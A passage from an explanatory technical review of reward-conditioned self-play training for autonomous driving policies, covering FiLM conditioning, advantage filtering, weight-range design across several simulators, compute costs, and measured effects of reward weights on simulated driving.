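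Sisask and colleagues bring in the weights earlier in one of their two networks, a Transformer. It turns every lane segment, vehicle and other item into a token, which here is a list of 128 numbers. Before the tokens interact, a FiLM layer (short for feature-wise linear modulation) uses the conditioning vector c to calculate a multiplier s(c) and an offset b(c) for each feature h:

h′ = s(c) × h + b(c)

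Suppose one feature is large for vehicles that are close and approaching. The layer could learn to double it when the collision weight is high and halve it when the weight is low. In the Transformer's next stage, each token gathers information from the others according to how relevant they appear. By changing the features, the reward weights can therefore influence which vehicles get the most attention as well as how the network responds.

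A network with concatenation can also learn such interactions in its later layers, so FiLM does not necessarily make new driving styles possible. It may make them easier to learn, but the Tartu results don't show whether it does. Sisask and colleagues' other network uses max pooling and an LSTM and trained on about eleven times as much driving as the Transformer, so any difference between their results could come from the architecture, the memory or the amount of experience.

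### Discarding most of the samples

As training progresses, more and more of the data comes from uneventful driving, such as following a straight road between junctions. The critic accurately predicts the return in these situations, so the advantages are close to zero and the samples barely change the policy. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues discard these samples to save computing time, a technique they call advantage filtering.

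In each iteration, the program finds the largest absolute advantage in the pool and updates a running average:

new average = 0.25 × current largest advantage + 0.75 × old average

It then discards every sample whose absolute advantage is below 1% of that average. The cutoff scales with the advantages, so multiplying the whole reward by ten doesn't change how the method works. This filter removes about 80% of the samples on average, and more than 90% early in training. Training speed rises from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps per second because the program still simulates every step but calculates updates for only about a fifth of them.

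Filtering also improved the final policy, which surprised Cusumano-Towner and colleagues. In a smaller experiment of 660 GPU-hours, the version without filtering levelled off at a substantially lower score on a CARLA benchmark and ran out of time on up to 5% of its goals. The researchers suggest that filtering may help wherever collecting data takes fewer resources than computing updates. *Pictura* uses the same cutoff.

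Because all agents share one cutoff, reward conditioning also affects which samples stay in the pool. If the largest advantage averages 3, for example, the cutoff is 0.03. For an agent with a comfort weight of 0.1, a single jolt reduces the reward by 0.1, and the sample may well stay in the pool. For an agent with a comfort weight of 0.01, the same jolt reduces the reward by 0.01, so the program will discard the sample unless the action has another important effect.

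When the comfort weight is low, small differences in comfort barely change the reward, so they would have little effect on training even without the filter. The filter removes that effect entirely, unless the differences add up over several steps. PPO also rescales the advantages within each batch, but by the same factor for every agent, so agents with large weights still influence the update more.

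### When a collision ends the episode

In most of these systems, a weight affects only the reward. Sisask and colleagues also use it to determine whether an agent can continue after a crash. An agent that hits another vehicle ends its episode if its collision weight is at least 0.5, and one that hits the edge of the road ends its episode if its off-road weight is at least 0.5. Below those values, the agent receives the penalty and drives on. They explain that a real drive ends after a collision, so no further rewards can follow.

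Ending the episode can reduce the car's total reward more than the collision penalty does. In the Tartu simulator, the penalty is the weight times (1 + 0.1 × speed), and each waypoint earns 0.25. If a car crashes at 10 m/s with a weight of 0.49, the penalty is 0.98 and the car can still collect its remaining waypoints. With a weight of 0.5, the penalty is 1.00 and the episode ends, so the car loses those waypoints. If four remain, the total loss from the crash rises from 0.98 to 2.00, ignoring discounting.

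Increasing the weight from 0.49 to 0.5 therefore changes the task, even though the conditioning vector barely changes. The proof that raising one weight never lowers the corresponding return does not cover this change, because it compares policies under the same rules. The network also has to learn a sudden change in value at 0.5, although the weight is a continuous input.

The agent is not penalized in this way for reaching the time limit. When an episode stops there, both GIGAFLOW and the Tartu system add the critic's estimate of the return that would have followed, so the agent learns as if the drive had continued. The critic needs the weights for this estimate too, because the value of continuing depends on them.

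Other projects end the drive regardless of the weight. In *Pictura*, an agent that collides, leaves the road or runs a red light stays where it is for the rest of the episode. BehaviorBench removes agents that collide or leave the road. In these systems, an agent has a reason to avoid crashing before it reaches its goal, even if its collision weight is zero. In the Tartu system, a collision at that weight brings no penalty and the drive goes on, so the agent has no direct reason to avoid it. The same low weight can therefore produce a much more reckless driver in one simulator than in another.

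### Computing costs

Adding a conditioning vector makes the network only slightly larger, but learning to drive in self-play takes a very large amount of simulated experience. The table compares the training runs. GPU-hours are calculated from the hardware and duration, except for GIGAFLOW, where Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report them.

| Training run | Hardware | Duration | GPU-hours | Simulated driving |
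|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIGAFLOW | 8 A100 GPUs | Just under 10 days | 1,900 | 1.6 billion km (9,500 years) |
| *TerraTransfer*, driving policy | 16 A100 GPUs | 4 days | About 1,540 | 2.4 billion km |
| BehaviorBench, conditioned policy | 8 L40S GPUs | About 20 hours | About 160 | About 320 years |
| Tartu, max-pooling network | 1 B200 GPU | 8–10 days | 190–240 | 630 years |
| Tartu, Transformer | 1 B200 GPU | 8–10 days | 190–240 | 57 years |

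At the cloud prices that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used, simulating a million kilometres cost less than $5, so the full GIGAFLOW run cost less than $8,000. The runs used different chips, so their chip-hours are not equivalent. Their steps also differ in length, at 0.3 seconds for GIGAFLOW and 0.1 for BehaviorBench. GIGAFLOW simulated a trillion steps, ten times as many as BehaviorBench's 100 billion, which amounts to thirty times as much driving time.

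Distelzweig and colleagues count GIGAFLOW's large training budget among the practical drawbacks of reward conditioning. Their own conditioned policy needed less than a tenth of the GPU-hours, but it had an easier task, in a simulator with no traffic lights or stop signs where each car disappears as soon as it reaches its goal.

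## Choosing the distribution of weights

Under reward conditioning, the designer chooses a range of weights for each reward term, and a rule for drawing weights from it, instead of a single fixed weight. These choices determine which driving styles the policy learns and, in self-play, what kinds of drivers it trains with.

The table compares the ranges in five driving systems. Gigapixel is the simulator of Rowe and colleagues, and Tartu is the system of Sisask and colleagues. A single number means the value is fixed. All random values except Tartu's two lane weights come from uniform distributions, which make every value in the range equally likely.

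| Parameter | GIGAFLOW | BehaviorBench | Gigapixel | Pictura | Tartu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per goal or waypoint | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Collision | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 1 |
| Off-road | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 1 |
| Red light | 0 to 1 | none | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Comfort | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.01 |
| Speeding | none | none | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | none |
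| Lane alignment, in thousandths | 0.25 to 25 | 0.25 to 25 | 0.25 to 25 | 0.25 to 25 | 0.025 to 25 |
| Extra factor for speed against traffic | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 | none |
| Lane centring, in thousandths | 0.25 to 7.5 | 0.25 to 7.5 | 0.25 to 7.5 | 0.25 to 7.5 | 0.025 to 2.5 |
| Reversing, in thousandths | 0.25 to 7.5 | 0.25 to 7.5 | 0.25 to 7.5 | 0.25 to 7.5 | none |
| Forward motion, in thousandths | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 to 5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
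| Time, in thousandths | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 to 0.05 | 0.025 | none |
| Preferred lane position, in metres | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| Goal radius, in metres | 2 to 12 | 2 to 12 | 2 to 12 | 2 to 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Permitted arrival speed, in m/s | 3 | 3 to 30 | 1 to 5 above the top recorded speed | 0 to 20 | none |

Gigapixel and Pictura draw twelve values for each agent, GIGAFLOW and BehaviorBench draw ten, and Tartu draws eight. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report 12 conditioning parameters for GIGAFLOW, but their list of ranges contains ten random values and three fixed ones. CoPark doesn't fit into the table because it has only two random weights.

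### The same range can mean different penalties

The numbers in the table are not directly comparable because the systems define their terms differently. A waypoint earns 0.25 in Tartu and 1 in GIGAFLOW, so a penalty of 1 cancels four waypoints in Tartu but only one in GIGAFLOW. In the collision formulas, speed adds to the weight in GIGAFLOW and multiplies it in Tartu.

A car receives a comfort penalty at every simulation step in which it exceeds a limit, so the total penalty depends on the length of a step, which is 0.3 seconds in GIGAFLOW and 0.1 seconds in the other four systems. The next table converts some of the ranges into a common unit, the reward for one goal or waypoint. Each entry gives the penalty at the lowest and highest weights.

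| Event | GIGAFLOW | BehaviorBench | Gigapixel | Pictura | Tartu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash at 10 m/s | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 | 0 to 8 |
| Leaving the road at 10 m/s | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 8 |
| Running a red light | 0 to 1 | none | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 4 |
| Braking harder than 3 m/s² for one second | 0 to 0.33 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 |

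BehaviorBench and Pictura use GIGAFLOW's range for the comfort weight, but their steps are a third as long, so the same second of hard braking can incur three times the penalty. Their lane terms avoid this problem because the formula multiplies them by the step length. Tartu's lane terms are not multiplied by the step length. At the highest alignment weight, a Tartu car driving against traffic loses as much reward every second as it gains by reaching a waypoint.

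The systems also differ in how much reward a car can collect for reaching goals. A BehaviorBench car has only one goal, so at the highest collision weight, the penalty for a crash at 10 m/s is four times the reward for reaching that goal. A GIGAFLOW car can collect up to four goal rewards, and a Pictura car gets a new goal whenever it reaches the old one.

### Drivers who barely mind crashing

In all five systems, the ranges for the collision, off-road and comfort weights start at zero. A uniform draw is almost never exactly zero, but one GIGAFLOW car in ten gets a collision weight below 0.3. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues chose the range so that drivers would vary in risk tolerance, from very aggressive to very conservative.

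The formula for the collision penalty determines how reckless a car is at the lowest setting. In Tartu, that setting removes the penalty, but in GIGAFLOW the speed-dependent part remains. That part also makes the relative difference between drivers smaller at higher speeds. In a crash at 10 m/s, GIGAFLOW's most careful car loses four times as much reward as its least careful one, but at 20 m/s it loses only two and a half times as much.

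A designer who doesn't want such drivers can start the range higher. If the collision weight runs from 0.5 to 3, for example, every driver loses at least half a goal reward in any crash. But the policy is then never trained alongside neighbours who would risk a crash for a small gain, and the designer can't use it later to simulate them, for instance to test another planner.

A range of weights that excludes zero can still include drivers who are nearly indifferent to a penalty. GIGAFLOW's alignment weight, for example, has a minimum of 0.00025. At that weight, with the extra speed factor at zero, the penalty for driving against traffic for ten seconds is about 0.0025. With both values at their maximum, the penalty for the same ten seconds at 10 m/s is 2.75, more than the reward for two waypoints. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made this range wide so that the policy would occasionally encounter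 a car coming the wrong way.

### A wide range does not guarantee variety

Two drivers with different weights may drive identically. To produce varied driving, the range of weights must include points where the best behaviour changes. For example, a car waiting at a ten-second red light does better by running it if its weight is below 0.03 with one goal reward ahead, or below 0.13 with four. GIGAFLOW draws the weight uniformly between 0 and 1, so 3% of cars have a reason to run the light in the first case and 13% in the second. With four goal rewards ahead, the other 87% do better by waiting, whether their weight is 0.2 or 0.9.

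Raising the upper end of this range from 1 to 2 would make traffic less varied, because it would halve the share of cars with a reason to run the light without adding any new behaviour there. Tartu's range for the off-road weight may have a similar problem, since the weight's effect levels off above about 0.25.

Very small weights can matter if the alternatives are nearly equal in value. GIGAFLOW's reversing weight never exceeds 0.0075 per second. Even so, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that varying it makes some cars reach a goal behind them with a multi-point turn, while others make a U-turn or drive around the block.

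### Spreading draws over orders of magnitude

GIGAFLOW's weight for lane alignment ranges from 0.00025 to 0.025, a factor of 100. A uniform draw gives only 9% of the cars a weight below 0.0025, so cars with little incentive to align with their lane are uncommon, even though the range includes them.

Sisask and colleagues use a mixture of two ranges to produce more small weights. They draw half the alignment weights uniformly between 0.025 and 2.5 thousandths, and the other half uniformly between 2.5 and 25 thousandths. They draw the lane-centring weights in the same way, with the boundary between the two ranges at 0.25 thousandths.

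A third option is a log-uniform draw, which gives every tenfold span the same probability. If u is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, the weight is

weight = lowest × (highest / lowest)ᵘ

For Tartu's alignment range, the three methods would distribute the drivers as follows:

| Alignment weight, in thousandths | One uniform draw | Tartu's mixture | Log-uniform draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 to 0.25 | 1% | 5% | 33% |
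| 0.25 to 2.5 | 9% | 45% | 33% |
| 2.5 to 25 | 90% | 50% | 33% |

The best distribution depends on which weights the behaviour changes at. If it changes mostly at small weights, a uniform draw spends nearly all the training on drivers who behave alike. But a log-uniform draw can easily produce too many careless drivers. For example, drawing the red-light weight log-uniformly between 0.01 and 1 would put 56% of the cars below 0.13, where they could gain by running some lights. Both Tartu networks were trained with the mixture, so their results don't show whether it helped.

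The scaling of the network's input also matters. BehaviorBench's linear rescaling maps an alignment weight of 0.00025 to −1 and a weight ten times as large to −0.82. The network can easily respond almost identically to these two inputs, although the second weight penalizes the same mistake ten times as heavily. Taking the logarithm before rescaling would map the second weight to 0, the middle of the interval from −1 to 1.

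GIGAFLOW draws its reward weights uniformly but uses a mixture for vehicle properties. Its throttle and steering factors lie between 0.8 and 1.25, with half the draws below 1 and half above. A single uniform draw over that range would make only 44% of the vehicles less responsive than normal. *Pictura* describes the same rule for its vehicles and also draws its reward weights uniformly.

### Independent weights and weights with a fixed sum

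All five systems draw each weight independently, so a driver who strongly avoids collisions may ignore red lights. Few drivers are careful in every respect. Only one GIGAFLOW car in 27 has its collision, off-road and red-light weights all in the top third of their ranges, and extreme combinations of many weights are rarer.

Sampling the weights independently helps the policy learn what each one does. If the red-light weight were always a third of the collision weight, the policy could not learn from the training data which of the two to respond to at a red light. A user who later changed only one of them would also be entering a combination that never occurred in training.

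When a penalty multiplies two factors, its distribution can be skewed toward small values even if each factor is drawn independently and uniformly. GIGAFLOW's penalty for driving against traffic at speed depends on the product of the alignment weight and the extra speed factor. This product is below a tenth of its maximum for about a third of the cars, although each factor alone is that low for only about a tenth of them.

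*Pictura* makes the weights depend on the type of agent. For pedestrians, the simulator keeps the goal and collision weights, sets all the others to zero, and limits the goal radius to 0.5 metres. Pedestrians therefore have no incentive to stay in the middle of a lane.

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning often use non-negative weights that add up to 1. The set of all such lists of weights is called a simplex. With two objectives, a single number determines both weights, as in Adam and Schmidtner's traffic-light controller. With more objectives, a common choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which makes all lists equally likely when all its parameters are 1.

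This distribution gives a particular objective more than half the total weight in a quarter of draws when there are three objectives, but in only one draw out of 512 when there are ten. Most drivers would therefore have fairly balanced priorities. Other Dirichlet distributions favour lists dominated by a few large weights, which would produce drivers that focus on fewer objectives.

The fixed sum also restricts what a user can change, since raising one weight means lowering others. If all the others shrink in proportion, the best policy is the same as if the user had raised that weight alone, because the best policy depends only on the ratios between weights. If the user lowers just one other weight instead, they change two priorities at once.

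### What the fixed terms do

Driving systems fix the reward for reaching a goal, which sets the scale for all the other weights, so the weights don't need a fixed sum. If the goal reward varied as well, many draws would be redundant, since doubling every weight leaves the best policy unchanged. Some cars would also have almost no reason to go anywhere and could block the road for others.

GIGAFLOW, BehaviorBench and Pictura also fix the weights on forward motion and time. Rowe and colleagues draw each weight between zero and twice GIGAFLOW's value, which keeps its average equal to GIGAFLOW's. In their episodes, which last at most 20 seconds, a car can earn up to 0.1 for forward motion but lose at most 0.001 to the time penalty. The policy can therefore almost always ignore the time weight it receives as input.

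The range of the permitted arrival speed can matter more than many of the weights, although it is not a weight itself. In GIGAFLOW, every car has to slow to 3 m/s to receive the reward at its final destination. BehaviorBench varies this limit up to 30 m/s, which lets a car pass through its goal at motorway speed. Rowe and colleagues add a random 1 to 5 m/s to the highest speed in the recorded human drive and use the result both as the arrival limit and as the speed limit for the speeding penalty.

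### One draw for each car

In all five systems, every agent has its own weights. If the program drew one set for the whole scene, every car would meet only cars with the same weights, and the policy could learn to predict its neighbours' behaviour from its own weights. For example, it could learn to expect other cars to give way whenever its own collision weight is high, which would fail among real drivers.

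Drawing weights per car also changes which encounters occur. In Tartu, a tenth of the cars have a collision weight below 0.1. With separate draws, both cars in an encounter are this reckless 1% of the time. With one draw per scene, it would be 10%. A single draw per scene would also rule out encounters between a car below 0.1 and one above 0.9, which make up 2% of encounters under separate draws.

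Drawing weights separately for each car also gives more variety for the same amount of simulation. A GIGAFLOW world averages about 75 cars, so one draw per world would produce about one seventy-fifth as many sets of weights.

### When a range is too narrow or too wide

A narrow range of weights makes learning easier, but it gives the user fewer styles to choose from and fills the simulation with similar drivers. With a wide range, the network uses capacity and training time on styles that nobody may want. Dosovitskiy and Koltun's Doom agent, for example, made slightly fewer kills on its original task after training on the wider range.

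In self-play, training time spent on drivers that no one would want to deploy isn't entirely wasted, because those drivers are also part of the traffic. For example, a driver who ignores red lights may be a useful hazard for the others to learn to handle.

A wide range also gives cars with large weights more influence on training. If all GIGAFLOW cars crashed equally often and the penalty did not depend on speed, the third of cars with collision weights above 2 would account for 56% of all collision penalties, and the third with weights below 1 for only 11%. In practice, cars with high weights should crash less, which would reduce the imbalance. The critic usually minimizes squared errors, so an error ten times as large counts a hundred times as much.

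In systems that use advantage filtering, such as GIGAFLOW and Pictura, the range of one term's weight can affect how well the policy learns another term. If the maximum collision weight were 30 instead of 3, the filter's cutoff could rise from about 0.03 to about 0.3. Exceeding a comfort limit for one step reduces the reward by at most 0.1, so the filter would then discard many of the samples from which the policy learns to drive smoothly.

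With more random weights, the draws also cover the possible combinations more thinly. GIGAFLOW's full run included at least 830 million draws. Dividing each of its ten ranges into three parts gives 59,049 combinations, each drawn about 14,000 times on average. With ten parts per range, there are ten billion combinations, and most are never drawn. The network has to generalize to these from similar drivers.

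### Changing the distribution during training

The five systems keep their weight ranges fixed throughout training. *CoPark* has a curriculum, but it applies to the scenes, which start with few cars and become more crowded. For the weights, it follows GIGAFLOW's method of conditioning each agent separately.

Methods that train a separate policy for each set of weights can use earlier results to choose the next set. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* builds on this kind of search. The earlier example of the fast and smooth drivers shows how this search works.

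Suppose the search has found these two drivers by training one at a speed weight of 1 and the other at 0, and each scores 10 at its own weight. At a speed weight of 0.5, both score only 5, while convexity allows a score of up to 10. A better driver could therefore gain up to 5 points, so the search trains its next policy at this weight.

If the search finds the moderate driver with returns of 6 and 6, the best known driver changes at speed weights of 0.4 and 0.6, where the best known score is 6. Convexity limits the score at these weights to 6.8, so the possible gain is at most 0.8. The search continues at the weights with the largest possible gain and can stop once all the possible gains are small.

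These limits hold only if each trained policy is optimal for its weights, which is hard to guarantee for a neural network. The number of points to check also grows quickly with the number of weights. Training a conditioned policy could still use the idea by drawing more weights from regions where the policy's behaviour is changing or its returns are improving.

An automatic search could also cover whole ranges. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used population-based training to tune some settings of the learning algorithm and the simulator. This method trains several versions in parallel and replaces weak ones with modified copies of strong ones. They ran it on a single map with less randomization, and it influenced choices such as the 0.3-second time step.

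Applying the technique to the weight ranges would require a test outside self-play. A range that contains only careful drivers would probably lead to few crashes in self-play, so a search that minimized those crashes could remove all the difficult drivers.

### Tuning the ranges instead of the reward

Distelzweig and colleagues argue that reward conditioning moves the design work from shaping the reward to searching for the right distribution of weights. Ten fixed weights require ten numbers, whereas ten ranges require twenty, plus a decision about how to draw from each. Testing a new distribution also takes a new training run, just as testing a new fixed reward does.

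But a range can be less precise than a fixed weight because it only needs to contain a good value, which the designer can look for after training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest adjusting the conditioning vector until the policy drives as much as possible like an ideal driver in recorded data. In one analysis, they tried 200 random vectors on nuPlan scenarios with the same trained network. Training a separate policy for each vector would have taken 380,000 GPU-hours if each policy needed as much compute as their full run.

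A conditioned policy can help to choose a fixed reward. Distelzweig and colleagues also trained an unconditioned policy with the full set of reward terms. Its reward weights match those that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues chose for their long safety test of the conditioned GIGAFLOW policy, except for the red-light weight, which is unnecessary in BehaviorBench.

The ranges also seem reusable, since BehaviorBench, Gigapixel and Pictura adopted most of GIGAFLOW's. This saved their designers from searching for their own, but it doesn't show that the ranges are good. The comfort penalty per second tripled in BehaviorBench and Pictura even though its range stayed the same.

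The objection is stronger where the distribution shapes the traffic. After training, a user can choose a different driving style, but can't change which neighbours the policy learned to deal with. The user also can't reliably set a weight outside its training range, and this limit may already matter. The main tests of GIGAFLOW, Gigapixel and Tartu all used the maximum collision and off-road weights. When the best setting in a search lies at the edge of the range, the usual next step is to extend the range, but testing whether a higher maximum would produce a safer driver would take another full training run.

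## How far the weights change the driving

A policy may ignore the reward weights it is given, so three projects checked how their policies respond to them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compared the paths cars took under random weights, Sisask and colleagues counted events during training, and Distelzweig and colleagues compared three fixed profiles.

### Different paths to the same goal

The evidence from GIGAFLOW is mostly qualitative. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues plotted a car's trajectories to three goals with fixed weights and with random ones, and the trajectories to each goal varied more with random weights. They also report that lowering the red-light weight makes the policy more likely to run red lights when this helps it achieve something else, but they don't say how often it does so at each weight.

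A more systematic test ranked the parameters by their influence on the car's trajectory. This was the analysis with 200 random conditioning vectors in nuPlan scenes. The researchers sorted the resulting trajectories into clusters. For each parameter, they then calculated the mutual information with the clusters:

information = H(cluster) − H(cluster | parameter)

H(cluster) is the uncertainty, in bits, about which cluster a trajectory belongs to. The second term is the uncertainty that remains after learning the parameter's value. If half the cars take the left lane and half the right, the uncertainty is 1 bit. A parameter that determines the lane then provides 1 bit of information, and an irrelevant one provides none.

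A single parameter usually dominated, so after each round the researchers fixed the strongest parameter and repeated the analysis. These were the first six:

| Rank | Parameter | Effect on the car's path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preferred lane position | A car that prefers the right side of its lane picks the left lane, further from the road edge, and vice versa |
| 2 | Goal radius | With a small radius, the car changes lanes to get closer to the goal |
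| 3 | Lane centring | With a high weight, the car stays in its lane even if changing lanes would bring more progress |
| 4 | Comfort | With a weight near zero, the car turns more aggressively to stay within its lane |
| 5 | Lane alignment | With a low weight, the car makes a U-turn to reach a goal behind it |
| 6 | Extra factor for speed against traffic | With a low value, the car takes a wider, more comfortable turn |

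The preferred lane position shifts by at most half a metre in either direction, but this small shift can change which lane a car chooses. The effect of one weight also depends on the others. According to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, cars with a low comfort weight turn harder because this earns them more reward for lane centring. Lowering the comfort weight should therefore matter less if the centring weight is also very low.

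The collision, off-road and red-light weights are not among the first six, but they may still have an effect. The scenes last no more than about 14 seconds and cover less than 100 metres, so there may be no risk worth taking in many of them. Mutual information is also low when a weight affects only rare events. A weight that decides whether a car does something seen in only 1% of trajectories can provide at most 0.08 bits, even if the event is a crash.

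### Off-road events in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues measured rare events by recording them during the last 10% of their Transformer's training and comparing them with the weights of the cars involved. This works much like a randomized experiment because the program draws the weights independently for every car. Cars with a low off-road weight do not differ systematically from the rest in their other weights, and all cars drive in the same kind of traffic.

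Cars with a lower off-road weight hit the edge of the road more often, but only when the weight is below about 0.25. Three-quarters of all cars draw a weight above that, and they all avoid the edge equally well.

Sisask and colleagues suggest that hitting the road edge brings little benefit except at very low weights. The size of the penalty makes this plausible. At a weight of 0.25, leaving the road at 10 m/s subtracts 0.5 from the reward, as much as two waypoints add. A car is unlikely to gain that much by cutting a corner across the road edge.

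The off-road events that remain are probably mistakes, and a larger penalty did not make them rarer. The policies still made such mistakes in later tests at the maximum weights. The researchers examined 56 failures in Waymax, a simulator that uses Waymo's recordings of real traffic. In 18% of these, the vehicle drove too close to the road edge and hit it. In another 14%, its rear end hit the edge as it turned away.

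The flat region includes 0.5. At this weight and above, hitting the edge ends the episode, but even this extra loss does not make the events rarer. This also helps to rule out a distortion in the counts, because the number of events would drop at 0.5 if cars with lower weights often hit the edge several times in one episode.

### Collisions depend on both cars

In 49% of the collisions in Tartu, one of the cars had a collision weight below 0.1. With independent uniform draws, only 1 − 0.9² = 19% of pairs include such a car. Pairs in which both weights were below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions.

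The next table shows the remaining shares, which follow from these figures if the 49% includes collisions between two such cars. The last column is the share of collisions divided by the share of pairs.

| Collision weights | Share of pairs | Share of collisions | Collision rate relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 0.1 | 1% | 8% | 8 |
| One below 0.1 | 18% | 41% | 2.3 |
| Neither below 0.1 | 81% | 51% | 0.6 |

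Two cars are about 3.6 times as likely to collide if one has a weight below 0.1, and about 13 times as likely if both do, compared with a pair in which neither does. Each car with a low weight seems to multiply the risk by the same factor, since 3.6 × 3.6 is about 13. These ratios may be somewhat too high, because cars with low weights keep driving after a crash and can crash again.

Sisask and colleagues find that when one car has a low weight, the other car's weight makes little difference. The table shows that this can't hold if the other weight is also below 0.1, but it may matter little whether that weight is 0.3 or 0.9. The researchers suggest that drivers avoid collisions together, and that one driver alone can do only a limited amount to prevent them.

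This limits how far a car can reduce its collisions by raising its own weight. By the figures above, if a car's weight is above 0.1, about 29% of its collisions are with the 10% of cars whose weights are below 0.1, and raising its weight further would prevent few of those.

Cars with low and high weights face the same traffic, so the comparison also meets the main condition of the earlier proof that raising one weight never lowers the corresponding return. The proof allows the effect to be zero, and the off-road weight has almost no effect over most of its range.

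### Position within the lane

The preferred lane position has a much more even effect. In Tartu, it ranges from −0.3 to 0.3 metres, with positive values to the right of the lane's centre. The cars' actual positions cluster closely around the preferred one, except near 0.3 metres, where the cars do not move far enough to the right. Sisask and colleagues suspect that the road edge often leaves too little room there.

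Cars follow this preference although very little reward depends on it. Half of them have a lane-centring weight below 0.00025. At that weight, driving 0.3 metres away from the preferred line for ten seconds reduces the reward by about 0.008, which is 3% of the reward for one waypoint. But a car can usually move over by 0.3 metres without arriving later, so even a tiny reward can determine its position.

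### Three profiles from one network

Distelzweig and colleagues changed all the important parameters together to produce three recognizable styles. They entered these values:

| Parameter | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Off-road | 0.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Comfort | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Lane alignment, in thousandths | 1 | 15 | 25 |
| Extra factor for speed against traffic | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
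| Lane centring, in thousandths | 0.25 | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| Reversing, in thousandths | 0.25 | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| Preferred lane position, in metres | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Goal radius, in metres | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Permitted arrival speed, in m/s | 30 | 20 | 5 |

Each profile controlled one car in 1,000 scenes that the researchers selected from Waymo's recordings for their crossing paths, near-collisions and dense traffic. The other cars used the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a set of rules that makes a car follow its lane, keep a safe gap to the car ahead and otherwise approach a target speed.

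The aggressive profile collided most often, had the lowest comfort score and reached the most goals. Its comfort weight of zero let it brake hard without a penalty, which should have helped it avoid crashes, but its other settings must have outweighed this advantage. Its penalty for a crash at 10 m/s is only 1.2, compared with 4 for the normal and cautious profiles.

The normal and cautious profiles had similar comfort scores, although the cautious one has twice the comfort weight. The comfort weight's effect may also level off, but the profiles differ in too many ways to be sure.

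The cautious profile reached the fewest goals. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute the differences in goal completion to the speed setting, which they describe as a target speed. But the reward uses this setting only as the maximum speed at the goal, so a cautious car has to slow to 5 m/s (18 km/h) there. Braking from 15 m/s at a comfortable 2.5 m/s² takes four seconds of a scene that lasts about nine. The cautious profile's lower success rate may therefore come partly from the stricter speed limit at the goal rather than from more careful driving.

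### Realism

The profiles also differ in how closely they resemble human driving, but their overall scores are similar. Distelzweig and colleagues measured this with the 2024 version of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a benchmark for simulated traffic. After one second of recorded driving, one profile took control of all the cars in the scene for about eight seconds, and the researchers repeated this 32 times. The score depends on how probable the recorded behaviour is, given the 32 simulations.

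The table gives the results for the 1,000 interactive scenes. Higher scores are better, and the last column is the average distance between the simulated and recorded positions.

| Profile of all cars | Overall realism | Acceleration | Collisions | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.675 | 0.240 | 0.878 | 7.3 m |
| Normal | 0.675 | 0.147 | 0.919 | 9.5 m |
| Cautious | 0.646 | 0.092 | 0.854 | 9.8 m |
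| Mixture of the three | 0.666 | 0.149 | 0.890 | 8.8 m |

Recorded driving scored 0.80 overall, which is effectively the ceiling. SMART, a model trained to imitate Waymo's recordings, scored 0.74, with a position error of 3.7 metres. IDM scored 0.67, about the same as the aggressive and normal profiles. The cautious profile was hardly more realistic than the unconditioned policy trained without comfort or lane terms, which scored 0.64.

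The overall score is a poor measure of how much the weights change the driving, because two profiles can differ from human drivers in different ways and still get the same score. The aggressive and normal profiles have the same overall score, but the aggressive one accelerates more like the recorded drivers, and the normal one matches them better on collisions. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the profiles are well separated. The three profiles are only samples from the range of possible weights, so other settings might score higher.

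### Why the cautious driver collides more than the normal one

In IDM traffic, the cautious profile collided slightly more often than the normal one. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to hesitation, since a car that stops and starts in dense traffic can cause conflicts that a more decisive driver would avoid. This is plausible because IDM cars react mainly to the vehicle ahead in their lane and may not allow for a car that hesitates halfway across a junction.

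The normal and cautious profiles have the same collision and off-road weights, both at the maximum of 3, so the result doesn't show that a higher collision weight makes a car less safe. The profiles differ in seven other parameters, and several of these could cause extra collisions even if the car doesn't hesitate.

The comfort weight is one candidate. Stopping from 10 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds, or 25 simulation steps. Excluding jerk, the total comfort penalty for this is 2.5 for a cautious car and 1.25 for a normal car. In a crash at 10 m/s, either car gets a penalty of 4 and loses the chance to earn the goal reward of 1. So hard braking is worthwhile for the normal car if the risk of a crash is above 25%, but for the cautious car only if it is above 50%. A cautious car can avoid the penalty by slowing down earlier and more gently, but not when another car suddenly cuts in.

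Another experiment supports this explanation. In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) limited how abruptly cars could move in PufferDrive, the simulator on which BehaviorBench runs. They trained separate policies under each set of limits instead of changing a reward weight. With no limits, 0.48% of cars collided. With limits at the extremes of human driving, 1.65% collided and 96.89% reached their goals. With tighter limits based on the comfort of seated passengers, 2.27% collided and 92.73% reached their goals.

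Rothenhäusler and colleagues conclude that passenger comfort directly restricts a car's ability to react defensively. They add that a comfort penalty still allows a hard evasive manoeuvre whenever the benefit outweighs the penalty. Their comfort limits allow no exceptions and apply to every car in the scene, so a comfort weight on a single car probably restricts defensive reactions less.

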